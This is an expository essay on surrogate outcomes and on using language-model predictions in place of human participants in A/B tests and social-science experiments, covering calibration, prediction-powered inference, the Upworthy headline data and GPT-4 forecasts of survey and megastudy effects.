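The drug raises the share of patients with a regular heartbeat from 31% to 93%, and survival would be 30 percentage points higher if every patient had a regular heartbeat than if none did. Yet the drug lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%. It mostly corrects the heartbeats of patients who hardly need it, and it disrupts some heartbeats among patients who cannot survive without a regular one. A sales pitch could similarly raise interest but lower sales, by exciting customers who would buy anyway and putting off the few who would buy only if interested.

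*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the statistician VanderWeele for judging the danger. Could the treatment harm the outcome without acting through the surrogate? Could some other factor explain the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome? Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome? The answer to the first question is yes for the pitch, and the answer to the third is yes for the heart drug.

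According to *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), the paradox cannot occur if higher values of the surrogate go with better outcomes, the treatment shifts the surrogate upwards across its whole range, and treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same value of the surrogate. The sales pitch fails the last condition because customers who heard it buy 0.5 less than customers with the same intentions who didn't.

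Yin and colleagues derive a test that needs less information. It applies when the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no and the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. It requires outcomes for the control group, but not for people who received the new treatment. To rule out harm, the surrogate must improve the outcome by more than a threshold that depends on the data. In the heart-drug example, the threshold is 37 percentage points and the effect of a regular heartbeat is 30, so the test would not have ruled out harm.

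### Combining several early measurements

A single surrogate can easily miss part of a treatment's effect, so researchers may use several. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them into a prediction of the final outcome, using two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and participants' early results. The second has early results and final outcomes but no information about the treatment. The surrogate index is the average final outcome in the second dataset among people with the same early results and background characteristics.

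Suppose an experiment with smaller classes raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. A model fitted to other pupils' records uses both scores to predict graduation. Each extra point in maths raises the predicted graduation rate by 0.5 percentage points, and each extra point in reading raises it by 1 percentage point. The predicted effect of smaller classes on the graduation rate is therefore 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

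This prediction is correct under three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random, given people's background. The early results must satisfy Prentice's criterion, known as surrogacy. The relationship between early results and final outcomes must also be the same in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the final outcome, researchers cannot use them to detect a failure of surrogacy. For instance, smaller classes might raise pupils' later earnings by improving their self-control, which test scores miss.

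Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up. They hid the long-term outcomes of participants in Riverside and built the index from three other sites, Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. An index based on the first six quarters gave an estimate close to the programme's real effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller. They could confirm this only because the nine years had already passed. They propose building a library of indices that have worked for many programmes of one kind, which researchers could then use to evaluate new programmes of that kind. Companies and schools have since run similar checks.

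Adding more early measurements makes it harder for an effect to bypass all of them, but *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even if the early results carry the whole effect. For example, people with a lot of free time may use an app more and keep it longer. A company that compares users will then credit heavy use with retention that is due to free time, and will overestimate how much a change that increases use will improve retention.

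An index built from past customers' intentions would predict that the sales pitch leads to 0.3 more purchases, but it actually leads to 0.2 fewer.

### A model's answer as the surrogate

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), who work at Spotify, apply this theory to language models in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. The three ask when a company could show the versions to simulated participants and still learn the effect on people.

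The simplest case would be a model whose answers have the same distribution as people's. Persson and colleagues consider this unrealistic and look for a weaker condition. They treat the model's answer as a surrogate for the person's response and restate the two assumptions. Surrogacy means that, among people with the same characteristics and the same model answer, knowing which version a person saw gives no further information about their response. Comparability means that a given model answer corresponds to the same average human response in the new simulated experiment as in the human data.

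Unlike a tumour, which is part of the process that kills the patient, the surrogate here is a model's answer, which has no influence on anyone who clicks a button. Persson and colleagues describe the answer as mediating the treatment's effect, but the mediation is purely statistical. It requires the answer to reflect everything in the new version that changes people's behaviour. Surrogacy fails if two versions receive the same forecast but people of the same kind respond to them differently.

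The link between the two kinds of answer is the calibration function, μ(x, y\*), the average human response among people with characteristics x for whom the model answered y\*. A company estimates it from experiments in which it has both the model's answers and people's. The paper's main theorem then gives the human effect:

effect = average of μ for simulated participants shown the new version − average of μ for those shown the old version

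The proof first uses surrogacy to replace each person's response with the average response of similar people with the same model answer, whichever version they saw. It then uses comparability to apply those averages to the simulated participants. Because assignment is random, the difference between the two groups is then a causal effect.

Calibration corrects errors of scale, so the model does not need to give realistic numbers. A model that reliably doubled every effect would do no harm. In one of the paper's simulations, the true effect was 0.30. The uncalibrated model gave about 0.75, while the calibrated estimate averaged 0.299.

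### Averaging several answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may predict a click rate of 0.8% on one occasion and 1.4% on the next. This noise weakens the apparent link between the model's answers and people's, which makes the calibration function too flat and the estimated effect too small. With a linear calibration function, the company recovers only a fraction R of the true effect:

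R = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / K)

K is the number of answers the company averages for each simulated participant. The signal variance measures how much the model's average answer differs between participants with the same characteristics. The noise variance measures how much its answers vary when the same question is repeated. If the noise variance is three times the signal variance, using one answer per participant recovers 25% of the effect, and averaging ten recovers 77%.

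Persson and colleagues suggest that averaging five to ten answers is often enough. In a simulation with deliberately extreme noise and a true effect of 0.30, their average estimate was 0.02 from single answers and 0.28 from averages of 200. Averaging removes only random error, so if the model's answers consistently leave out the loss of trust that a pitch causes, an average of 200 answers will leave it out too.

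### Two checks on the assumptions

If surrogacy holds, calibrated predictions should be right on average in both the treatment group and the control group. A company can check this on past experiments by fitting the calibration function on some of them, applying it to the others and calculating the average gap between real and predicted responses in each group. A gap too large to be chance is evidence against surrogacy or the fitted function, but a small gap doesn't prove that surrogacy holds or that the function is correct.

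The other check concerns overlap. A calibration function fitted on short, factual headlines says little about long, emotional ones. The paper measures the mismatch by the total variation distance, which is 0 if the human and simulated samples have identical distributions of characteristics and model answers, and 1 if the distributions have nothing in common. If no outcome is larger than B in absolute value, the calibrated effects in the two samples differ by at most:

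2B × (TV₀ + TV₁)

TV₀ and TV₁ are the distances for the control and treatment groups. The bound assumes the worst possible calibration function, so it tends to be very loose. It also covers only changes in the distribution of inputs. If people respond differently to the same inputs, the error can exceed the bound even when the two distributions match.

### Question headlines at Upworthy

Persson and colleagues tested the approach on data from Upworthy, a website that between 2013 and 2015 showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. They took the two most widely shown headlines from each usable test and kept the 417 tests in which exactly one was a question. Upworthy had assigned visitors at random, so the difference in click rates is a causal effect. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged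 its answers.

| Method | Estimated effect of a question (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model without calibration | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |

The model correctly predicted that questions reduce clicks, but without calibration it recovered only 39% of the effect. Linear calibration helped a little. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and can fit curved relationships, did better, but the best estimate is still a third too small. A 95% confidence interval for its shortfall runs up to about 0.1 percentage points, which is most of the effect. Persson and colleagues say these methods close the gap because the remaining difference from the human effect was no longer statistically significant, but that overstates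 the result.

For the checks, the researchers fitted the calibration on the earliest 80% of the tests and applied it to the rest. Linear calibration failed, with an average gap 3.8 standard errors from zero, while both tree-based methods passed. The earlier and later tests overlapped poorly, with total variation distances of about 0.83 and 0.82. With B set to 1, the bound on the error is 3.30, which rules out no possible error because two effects on a click rate can't differ by more than 2. The observed error in this comparison was at most 0.013 percentage points, perhaps because click rates drifted in the same way for both kinds of headline and the drift cancelled out.

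GPT-4o-mini's training data might have included the archive. When Persson and colleagues gave the model the first four words of 300 headlines, it could not complete them, which suggests that it had not memorised the text. It could still have learned from articles about Upworthy that question headlines do poorly.

The test also measured a single average over 417 pairs of headlines, but an editor choosing between two headlines for tomorrow's article needs the model to be right about that pair. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, the same researchers' account for a general audience, calls Upworthy a near-ideal case for language models because the headlines are short texts and models are trained on a great deal of writing about what makes people click. The effect of a new layout or price would be harder to predict.

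### Why past experiments cannot certify a new pitch

Two companies could have identical records of past sales pitches and use the same calibrated model. Each plans a new pitch, and the model forecasts a gain of 0.3 purchases per customer. At one company, the pitch doesn't reduce customers' trust, and the forecast is right. At the other, lost trust reduces purchases by 0.5 per customer, for a net fall of 0.2. Any test on past records would give both companies the same result, so they can find out which situation they are in only from the responses of customers who hear the new pitch.

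Persson and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that the assumptions are hardest to defend for interventions unlike any before, where a simulated experiment would save the most. Their simulation of this problem is less convincing than their argument. They calibrated a model on two old treatments and applied it to a new one with an effect the model could not capture. The estimate for the new treatment was off by 0.14 on a true effect of 0.72, but the estimate for the old treatments was proportionally worse, off by 0.12 on a true effect of 0.30.

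The choice of training data can make surrogacy more plausible. A model trained only on general data about people may fail to predict how a particular change affects a particular company's users. A model trained on the company's ordinary usage logs will learn how users behave but not how they react to changes. Persson and colleagues expect the best results from a model trained on past experiments with the treatment recorded, provided the new treatment resembles the old ones. Even then, as Spotify notes, a calibration function is specific to one version of one model and may stop working when the provider updates the model.

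If the company cares about sales in five years, the model's answer must be a valid surrogate for what customers do this week, and what they do this week must be a valid surrogate for sales in five years.

The remedy is a pilot, in which some real people receive the new treatment. Persson and colleagues choose its size by minimising the cost of the pilot plus the expected loss from a wrong decision. Suppose a pilot costs £2 per person and a bad pitch would lose £1 from each of a million customers. A pilot of 5,000 people would cost £10,000 and pay for itself if it reduced the chance of adopting a bad pitch by more than 1 percentage point. A company might reasonably skip the pilot for a small change to a headline, but a new pitch aimed at all customers would justify a large one.

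### Correcting predictions with real responses

Once a researcher has some real responses to the treatment, predictions can still make the experiment cheaper. Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods that use a small sample of real outcomes to correct a large sample of predictions. Van Loon and Kanopka develop it for randomised trials, which they call mixed-subjects trials when predictions supplement the human responses. For each group in the trial, the basic estimator is:

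average prediction in the large sample + average observed error in the human sample

A person's observed error is their real answer minus the model's prediction of it. Suppose a model predicts how 20,000 people would rate their intention to get vaccinated after reading a message, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the predictions average 62. Another 500 people from the same population read the message and give their own ratings. The model predicted an average of 61 for them, but their answers average 54, so the average observed error is −7 and the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55. In the control group, the predictions average 50 and the average observed error is −4, so the corrected estimate is 46. The estimated effect of the message is therefore 9 points, whereas the predictions alone would give 12.

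The model overestimated both groups by different amounts, and the method corrected each separately. The correction does not rely on surrogacy or assume that the model is accurate. If the model added 20 points to every prediction, the average prediction would rise by 20 and the average observed error would fall by 20, so the corrected estimate would not change. The method does require that the people in the two samples come from the same population, that their predictions come from the same model with the same instructions, and that the model has not seen the human sample's answers.

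### How many people the predictions save

The estimator can also start from the human answers. In the message group, the respondents' predictions averaged 61 against 62 in the large sample, so by chance the researcher probably drew people with slightly low intentions. The weighted version adjusts for this:

estimate = average answer + λ × (average prediction in the large sample − average prediction among respondents)

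Setting λ = 1 gives the basic estimator, 54 + 1 = 55, while setting λ = 0 leaves out the predictions and gives 54. The researcher chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

To find that value, suppose that answers and predictions both have a standard deviation of 1 within a group and a correlation of r, that n people respond, and that predictions are free. With unlimited predictions, the average in the large sample has no sampling error. What remains is the average of (answer − λ × prediction) among the respondents, which has variance:

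(1 − 2λr + λ²) / n

The variance is smallest when λ = r, where it equals (1 − r²)/n. Human answers alone give a variance of 1/n, so the best weighting multiplies it by 1 − r². With λ = 1 the variance is 2(1 − r)/n, which is more than 1/n if r is below 0.5, so adding poor predictions at full weight gives a worse estimate than leaving them out.

A trial needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.1² ≈ 1,570 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. If predictions correlate with answers at 0.5 within each group, it needs only 75% as many, or about 1,180.

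| Correlation within each group | Share of the variance left | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,570 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1,430 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1,180 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 300 |

Unlimited predictions are not essential. If there are ten predictions for each respondent, the researcher obtains about 91% of the possible reduction in variance.

The relevant correlation is between predicted and actual outcomes for individuals in the same group. People often cite a different correlation, between forecast and measured effects across many experiments, as evidence that models can predict human behaviour, but predicting individuals is usually much harder than predicting averages. A model that forecast the average response to every message perfectly, but gave everyone who read the same message the same prediction, would have a correlation of 1 across experiments. Its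 predictions would not vary within a group, so they would not reduce the number of participants needed.

The gains so far have been small. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Broska and others that added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35 by the formula above. Another study used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

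In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a guide to their software, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) give a more favorable example. A researcher has $5,000, a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on human responses buys 1,000 of them and gives a standard error of 0.0595. The best mix in the example combines responses from 970 people with 15,000 predictions, two for each of 7,500 other people, and gives a standard error of 0.0431. Matching that with human responses alone would take about 1,900 of them. However, the example's predictions are artificial, made by adding noise to the true answers, and their correlations with those answers are about 0.77 and 0.64 in the two groups. A trial with a correlation of 0.35 would save far less.

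Each person has two predicted answers, one with the treatment and one without. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what makes that person unusual, so the average of these differences is more precise than the difference between two separate groups. Van Loon and Kanopka also recommend separate weights for the treatment and control groups, because a model may predict ordinary behaviour well but reactions to a new message badly.

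### Validation and calibration

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of justifying the use of simulated participants. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model resembles people in one setting and then use it alone in another. They may check whether the model reproduces the direction or size of known effects, ask judges to tell human answers from simulated ones, or ask experts whether the simulated answers look plausible. In statistical calibration, researchers collect human responses in the study itself and use them to estimate and remove the model's error, as in a mixed-subjects trial.

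Heuristic validation is attractive because it requires no people in the new study. But a model may match people's responses in the old setting because it has memorised them, since published experiments often appear in training data. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which tested predictions on new scenarios. Even without memorisation, a model could make errors that distort the quantity of interest. To rule this out, a researcher would have to know that replacing people with the model leaves the relevant averages unchanged, and a researcher who knew that would have little reason to run a simulation.

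Calibration removes bias on average over many possible samples, but a small human sample can produce a bad correction in any one study. A sample large enough for a reliable correction may also be large enough to answer the question by itself. Hullman and colleagues think calibration is most justified in expensive, high-stakes research such as health trials, where even a 10% saving is worth some extra complexity. They accept heuristic methods for exploratory research.

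The Upworthy method falls between calibration and heuristic validation. It is calibration in that it corrects the model's errors with human data. But if a company applies the correction to a kind of headline that no one has tested, the company is relying on the new headlines resembling the tested ones, as in heuristic validation. The correction holds by design only if the human responses come from the treatment being evaluated.

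### Sampling from the optimised system

If a system is optimised against a forecast, the human sample used to correct the forecast must come from the optimised system's outputs. When the health agency used its weaker model to choose the best of 100 drafts, the winner's forecast effect was about 4.5 percentage points, but its expected effect was 2.75. If the agency had measured the model's average error on randomly chosen drafts, the correction would have been zero, because the forecasts for those drafts were right on average, and the agency would still have expected 4.5 points. On a random sample of winning drafts, the average error would have been about −1.75 points and the corrected estimate 2.75.

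A calibration function fitted on random drafts would have fixed this error by lowering high forecasts. It could not have corrected errors that appear only with optimised drafts, such as a wrong forecast for a message with fifteen statistics when past messages had at most three.

The same rule applies to a chatbot. Say a developer has logs of 50,000 conversations with the current version and a model that predicts whether each user was satisfied. The model predicts that 87% were satisfied. The developer picks 1,000 of these conversations at random and asks the users. The model predicted 86% for this sample, but only 71% of the users say they were satisfied. The model's estimate was 15 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the conversations is 87 − 15 = 72%. If satisfied users are more likely to reply, 72% is also too high.

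The correction would not be valid if simulated users had held the 50,000 conversations, because real users may ask different questions and give up at different points. It would also not apply to the next version of the chatbot, because the model may overrate that version's conversations by 25 points instead of 15. The developer would then need to ask a new random sample of users who had talked to that version.

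## How well predictions match past experiments

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, *Nature*, July 2026) is one of the largest tests of how well language models forecast experiments. It covers 70 survey experiments with nationally representative US samples. Together they include 469 effects and 119,330 participants, or about seven effects and 1,700 participants per experiment.

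The researchers who ran these experiments preregistered them, filing their plans before collecting data. This makes it harder to leave out failed comparisons. In an archive of striking published findings, a forecaster could do well just by predicting that every treatment works.

According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German newspaper article, GPT-4 received each study's design and answer scales, and profiles of invented participants listing their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. It then answered the survey as each participant. Ashokkumar and colleagues calculated the predicted effects by comparing the simulated answers across conditions. For example, if simulated participants' support for a carbon tax averages 58 out of 100 after reading an article about it and 50 after reading an unrelated one, the predicted effect is 8 points. If real participants'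 answers average 54 and 50, the real effect is 4 points.

The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) reported a correlation of 0.85 for an earlier version of the archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. In the *Nature* version, correlations were also high for prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This is useful because, as Bickley points out, companies can change or withdraw proprietary models such as GPT-4 without notice, leaving other researchers unable to repeat the test. He adds that GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups but was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

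### Human forecasters

GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This is a demanding comparison, because averaging many people's guesses removes much of their individual error. Combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts produced more accurate predictions than either alone.

Another contest had the opposite result. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a study in which language models and people forecast which of 30 technology ventures on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money. Forecasts from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the real outcomes, while those from the 346 managers and three investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Adding human judgments to the model's forecasts made them less accurate, an effect that lead author Felipe Csaszar calls the "Augmentation Trap".

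Simple averaging can produce both results. Suppose two forecasters have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the outcome, and their forecasts resemble each other only because both track the outcome. If both sets of forecasts are in standard units, the correlation of their average with the outcome is:

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + r₁r₂))

Averaging the predictions of two forecasters who each have a correlation of 0.8 gives a correlation of 0.88. But averaging a model at 0.74 with a person at 0.2 lowers the model's correlation to 0.62, and averaging it with a person at 0.45 would lower it to 0.73. Giving the better forecaster more weight would avoid this loss, but choosing the weights requires past cases with known outcomes.

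### What a pooled correlation hides

*Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026), an article about the *Nature* paper in the Spanish newspaper La Nueva España, suggests that a party choosing between two slogans could ask GPT-4 which would get the stronger reaction. A high correlation across 70 experiments does not show that GPT-4 can predict this correctly, because the experiments differ from one another far more than two slogans do. The following table gives invented results, in percentage points, for three studies with two messages each.

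| Study | Message | Forecast effect | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash offer | A | 20 | 11 |
| Cash offer | B | 22 | 10 |
| Letter from a doctor | A | 8 | 5 |
| Letter from a doctor | B | 10 | 4 |
| Poster | A | 2 | 2 |
| Poster | B | 4 | 1 |

The correlation across all six messages is 0.96. The model correctly predicts that cash has a larger effect than a letter, and a letter a larger effect than a poster. But in every study it ranks the worse message higher, so choosing between two messages at random would work better than using the model.

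Statisticians separate the two abilities by splitting the variance of the effects into a part that lies between studies and a part that lies within them. If the share that lies between studies, s, is the same for forecasts and real effects, the pooled correlation is a weighted average:

pooled r = s × between-study r + (1 − s) × within-study r

The between-study correlation compares the studies' average effects, and the within-study correlation compares each effect's distance from its own study's average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that s is 80%, the between-study correlation is 0.95 and the within-study correlation is 0.45. The pooled correlation is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85, the same as in the 2024 preprint.

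If the distributions are bell curves, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.85 picks the better of two messages 82% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.45 picks it 65% of the time. The party is choosing within one study, so the 65% figure applies.

The expected benefit shrinks even more than the accuracy. Suppose the true effects across the whole archive have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An agency that uses forecasts to choose the best of ten messages, and relies on the pooled figures, would expect its choice to beat the average message by 1.54 × 0.85 × 5 = 6.5 points. Within one study, the standard deviation is only √0.2 × 5 = 2.2 points, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.45 × 2.2 = 1.5 points.

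The pooled correlation alone only loosely constrains the within-study correlation. If s is 80%, a pooled correlation of 0.85 is compatible with any within-study correlation from 0.25 to 1. If s is 90%, the within-study correlation could be as low as −0.5.

The direction in which researchers subtract can also raise a pooled correlation. Many experiments compare two versions of a text, and either could count as the treatment. Suppose forecasts and real effects are nearly all positive, each with a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 2, and correlate at 0.3. If an analyst reverses the subtraction for both in a random half of the comparisons, the correlation rises to 0.86. Most of that correlation reflects knowing which text does better rather than by how much.

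A low within-study correlation can also be misleading, because it may come from sampling noise in the experiment rather than poor forecasts. With 400 people in each group, a measured effect has a standard error of 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 across the archive, even perfect forecasts would have a correlation of only 0.90 with the measured effects. Within studies, where the true effects vary less, that correlation would be 0.69. An observed within-study correlation of 0.45 would therefore correspond to a correlation of about 0.65 with the true effects.

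### Real figures from within one study

*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of the effects in a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effect sizes at 0.89, and the average forecasts of 119 human experts correlated at 0.87. The correlation for GPT-3.5, an older model, was 0.07.

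GPT-4's correlation is far above the invented 0.45, so a high within-study correlation is possible. But this is one experiment, and human experts also found its effects easy to predict. Predicting how perceptions vary with emotion and gender is probably easier than ranking ten rewordings of one vaccination reminder. The GPT-3.5 result also shows that a correlation measured for one model may not hold for another.

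Ashokkumar and colleagues also used a second archive, of 15 megastudies, that more closely resembles the agency's problem. A megastudy is a very large experiment that compares many treatments for the same outcome, such as dozens of ways to encourage people to go to the gym. The archive has 606 effects, about 40 per study, so a forecaster's score depends less on telling one kind of study from another. The correlations were lower than in the survey archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

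The drop has at least two possible reasons. Treatments designed for the same purpose may have similar effects, which makes them harder to rank. The megastudies also involved field experiments, taz reports, which record what people do in ordinary life, whereas the 70 survey experiments recorded only answers. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a review, also notes low correlations with field experiments in the earlier version of the work. Since the experts did no better, the drop is probably due more to the task than to the model, but an agency that has to choose a treatment faces the same difficulty either way.

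Even a weak correlation helps somewhat with such a choice. If the within-study correlation were 0.3, the treatment with the highest forecast out of 40 would on average be 0.65 standard deviations better than one picked at random. But if the treatments' true effects had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the gain would be about a third of a percentage point.

### Choosing interventions from the archive

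Ashokkumar and colleagues also used their archives to assess how useful the forecasts are for pilot testing, selecting interventions and identifying effects that need replication. They surveyed 460 social scientists about their likely uses of such predictions and the risks they saw.

An archive of past experiments is a good place to test how well a model selects treatments, because the real effect of every candidate is already known. A researcher can have the model pick one treatment from each study and compare its effect with those of the best and average treatments. This comparison measures what the agency cares about and includes any harm from rare, large errors, which a correlation can hide. But social scientists wrote all the candidates, so a model that picks well among them may not pick well among messages that a program generates or optimises.

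People can also use the same ranking to cause harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley explains that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set.

### Effects about twice too large

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, and taz reports that the human forecasters did the same. One possible reason is that some survey participants skim or skip the text. If half of the participants take in nothing, the average effect is half of what it would be among careful readers. GPT-4 processes every word of a message, and human forecasters, who have just read the message closely, may assume that participants will too.

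In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) found inflated effects in a different archive. They gave GPT-4 the materials of 154 psychological experiments from leading journals, with 618 main effects and 138 interactions. A main effect is the overall effect of a treatment, while an interaction is a difference in that effect between groups or situations. In a later version covering 156 experiments, three models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects and 46–63% of the interactions.

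These shares make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because most published experiments report effects. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 produced a significant effect in about 72% of cases where the original researchers had found none. A verifier with this false-positive rate would approve many useless treatments.

Inflating every effect by the same factor would not change a model's rankings, but the factor may differ between kinds of treatment. If a model tripled the effects of messages but got the effects of cash payments right, it would rank a message that raises vaccination by 2 points above a payment that raises it by 5, because it would predict a 6-point rise from the message.

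Overestimating every effect by the same factor is still a problem when the size of an effect matters. If the forecast effect is 0.2 standard deviations, a researcher needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the real effect is 0.1, an experiment of that size has only a 29% chance of detecting it, and the researcher may abandon a treatment that works.

Dividing every forecast by two is not quite the right correction either. The best linear correction multiplies a forecast's distance from the average forecast by:

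r × (standard deviation of real effects / standard deviation of forecasts)

If the forecasts vary twice as much as the real effects, this factor is 0.43 for the pooled correlation of r = 0.85, but only 0.23 for a within-study correlation of r = 0.45. So if GPT-4 predicts that one slogan will beat another by 4 points, the party should expect an advantage of about 0.9 points. Using the pooled correlation would give 1.7 points, and halving the predicted difference would give 2.

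### Experiments that the model could not have read about

To check whether GPT-4 had memorised published results, Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analysed studies that nobody had published or publicly posted by the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The correlation remained high. In the preprint, Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies, higher than the overall figure.

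This is good evidence that memorised results do not explain the correlation. Such evidence is unusual, judging by the review that Hullman and colleagues cite. The published and unpublished studies may differ in how easy their effects are to predict, so the higher figure for unpublished studies doesn't mean that GPT-4 predicts unfamiliar experiments better than familiar ones.

An unpublished study can still closely resemble published ones. If fifty published experiments have found that people support a policy more when their own party proposes it, the result of the fifty-first is easy to predict even if no one has posted it. Predicting from such precedents is a legitimate way to forecast. However, Lehr et al. (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data. Forecasts are therefore likely to be less accurate when someone uses them to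 search for new kinds of message.

Newer models' scores on the same archive would be harder to interpret. The preprint has been public since 2024, and more of the studies will have appeared in journals since. A model with a 2026 training cutoff may have been trained on their results, so a higher score could reflect either better forecasting or exposure to those results. Avoiding this problem requires testing new models on experiments that finish after their cutoff.

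### Accuracy and the commonest answer

Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago built an automated system to forecast the findings of 276 field experiments from the economics literature. Its forecasts were correct about 78% of the time, but were less accurate for experiments that involved ethnicity or social norms.

To interpret the system's 78% accuracy, readers need to know how often a rule that ignores the details of the experiment would be right. If 70% of published field experiments find an effect in the expected direction, a program that always predicts such an effect is right 70% of the time, and the system makes about a quarter fewer errors than that program. If the figure is 50%, the system makes less than half as many errors.

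The Brazilian magazine article *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* (Revista Bula) describes an experiment in which 1,511 adults in Serbia said how they would react to 56 simulated social media posts. They could like a post, dislike it, comment on it, share it or do nothing. Researchers gave 27 language models each person's profile and asked them to predict the reactions. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, but always guessing the most common responses would have been right about 79.3% of the time. People rarely share a post, for example, so a program can score well on sharing by never predicting it.

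The researchers then asked only whether a person would like or dislike a post. The two best models were right about 67% of the time, which was again slightly worse than always answering "like". Unlike that constant answer, though, the models identified some dislikes. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of likes and the share of dislikes that they predicted correctly, was about 65.5%, compared with 50% for always answering "like". The correlation between predicted and real answers was at most 0.29. The models could therefore tell people's reactions apart a little, but accuracy alone would not have shown whether they could or how well.

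### Right effects, wrong distributions

A simulation may get an average effect right without matching how people's answers vary. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared language models with people on nine published experiments in operations management, the study of decisions such as how much stock a shop should order. The models reproduced most of the effects the original researchers had tested for, but the spread of their answers differed from that in the human data.

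Suppose half of a group of shopkeepers order 40 newspapers each and the other half order 80. A model whose simulated shopkeepers all order 60 gets the average right. If a discount raises every real and simulated order by 10, the model also predicts the discount's effect correctly. But a publisher who wants to know how many shops will sell out needs the distribution of orders, which the model gets badly wrong.

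In some situations the distribution of responses matters most. In a *PNAS* paper that urges caution about using language models as human surrogates, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models on a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money. Each receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one unit less than the other player. Asking for 19 is best against someone who asks for 20, 18 is best against 19, and so on, so a player's choice depends on how far they expect the other to follow this reasoning. Nearly all the models and methods tested failed to reproduce the distribution of human choices. The reasons for failure varied and were hard to predict, and changing the language of the instructions or the model's role could alter the result.

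This is a strong objection to using a model as a general replacement for people, but a weaker one to using it to forecast average effects, because errors that are the same in both conditions cancel. The reverse mistake is to assume that a model whose answers are distributed realistically also estimates effects well. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) examines this mistake using a climate experiment in 62 countries. Suppose real answers average 50 in the control group and 52 in the treatment group. A model that predicts 51 and 50 is within 2 points in both groups, but it predicts that the treatment lowers the average by 1 point when it actually raises it by 2.

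Predictions for particular people are weaker still. A digital twin is a simulated participant that uses one real person's earlier answers to imitate them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with the people they imitated in a series of preregistered studies, and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between their answers. By the formula for mixed-subjects trials, predictions with that correlation would reduce the number of participants needed by only 4%.

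Differences in effects between groups, or interactions, are also hard to predict, as the low replication rates that Cui and colleagues found for them suggest. This is partly because the original experiments measure interactions less precisely. If a study divides its participants into two equal groups, the difference between the two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Evidence that models can predict main effects therefore doesn't show that they can predict the interactions an agency relies on when it sends one message to young people and another to old people.

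### Training on recorded answers

General-purpose models such as GPT-4 learned about people as a by-product of learning to predict text. A developer can instead train a model directly on what people did in experiments. Kolluri and colleagues did so with SocSci210, a dataset that an automated pipeline compiled from openly available experiments. Fine-tuning on its records makes a model assign a higher probability to the answer a participant gave, given the participant's background, the material they saw and the question.

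The training signal here is a measurement of real people's answers. The experiment also fixes the message, so the model cannot raise its score by choosing persuasive-sounding words.

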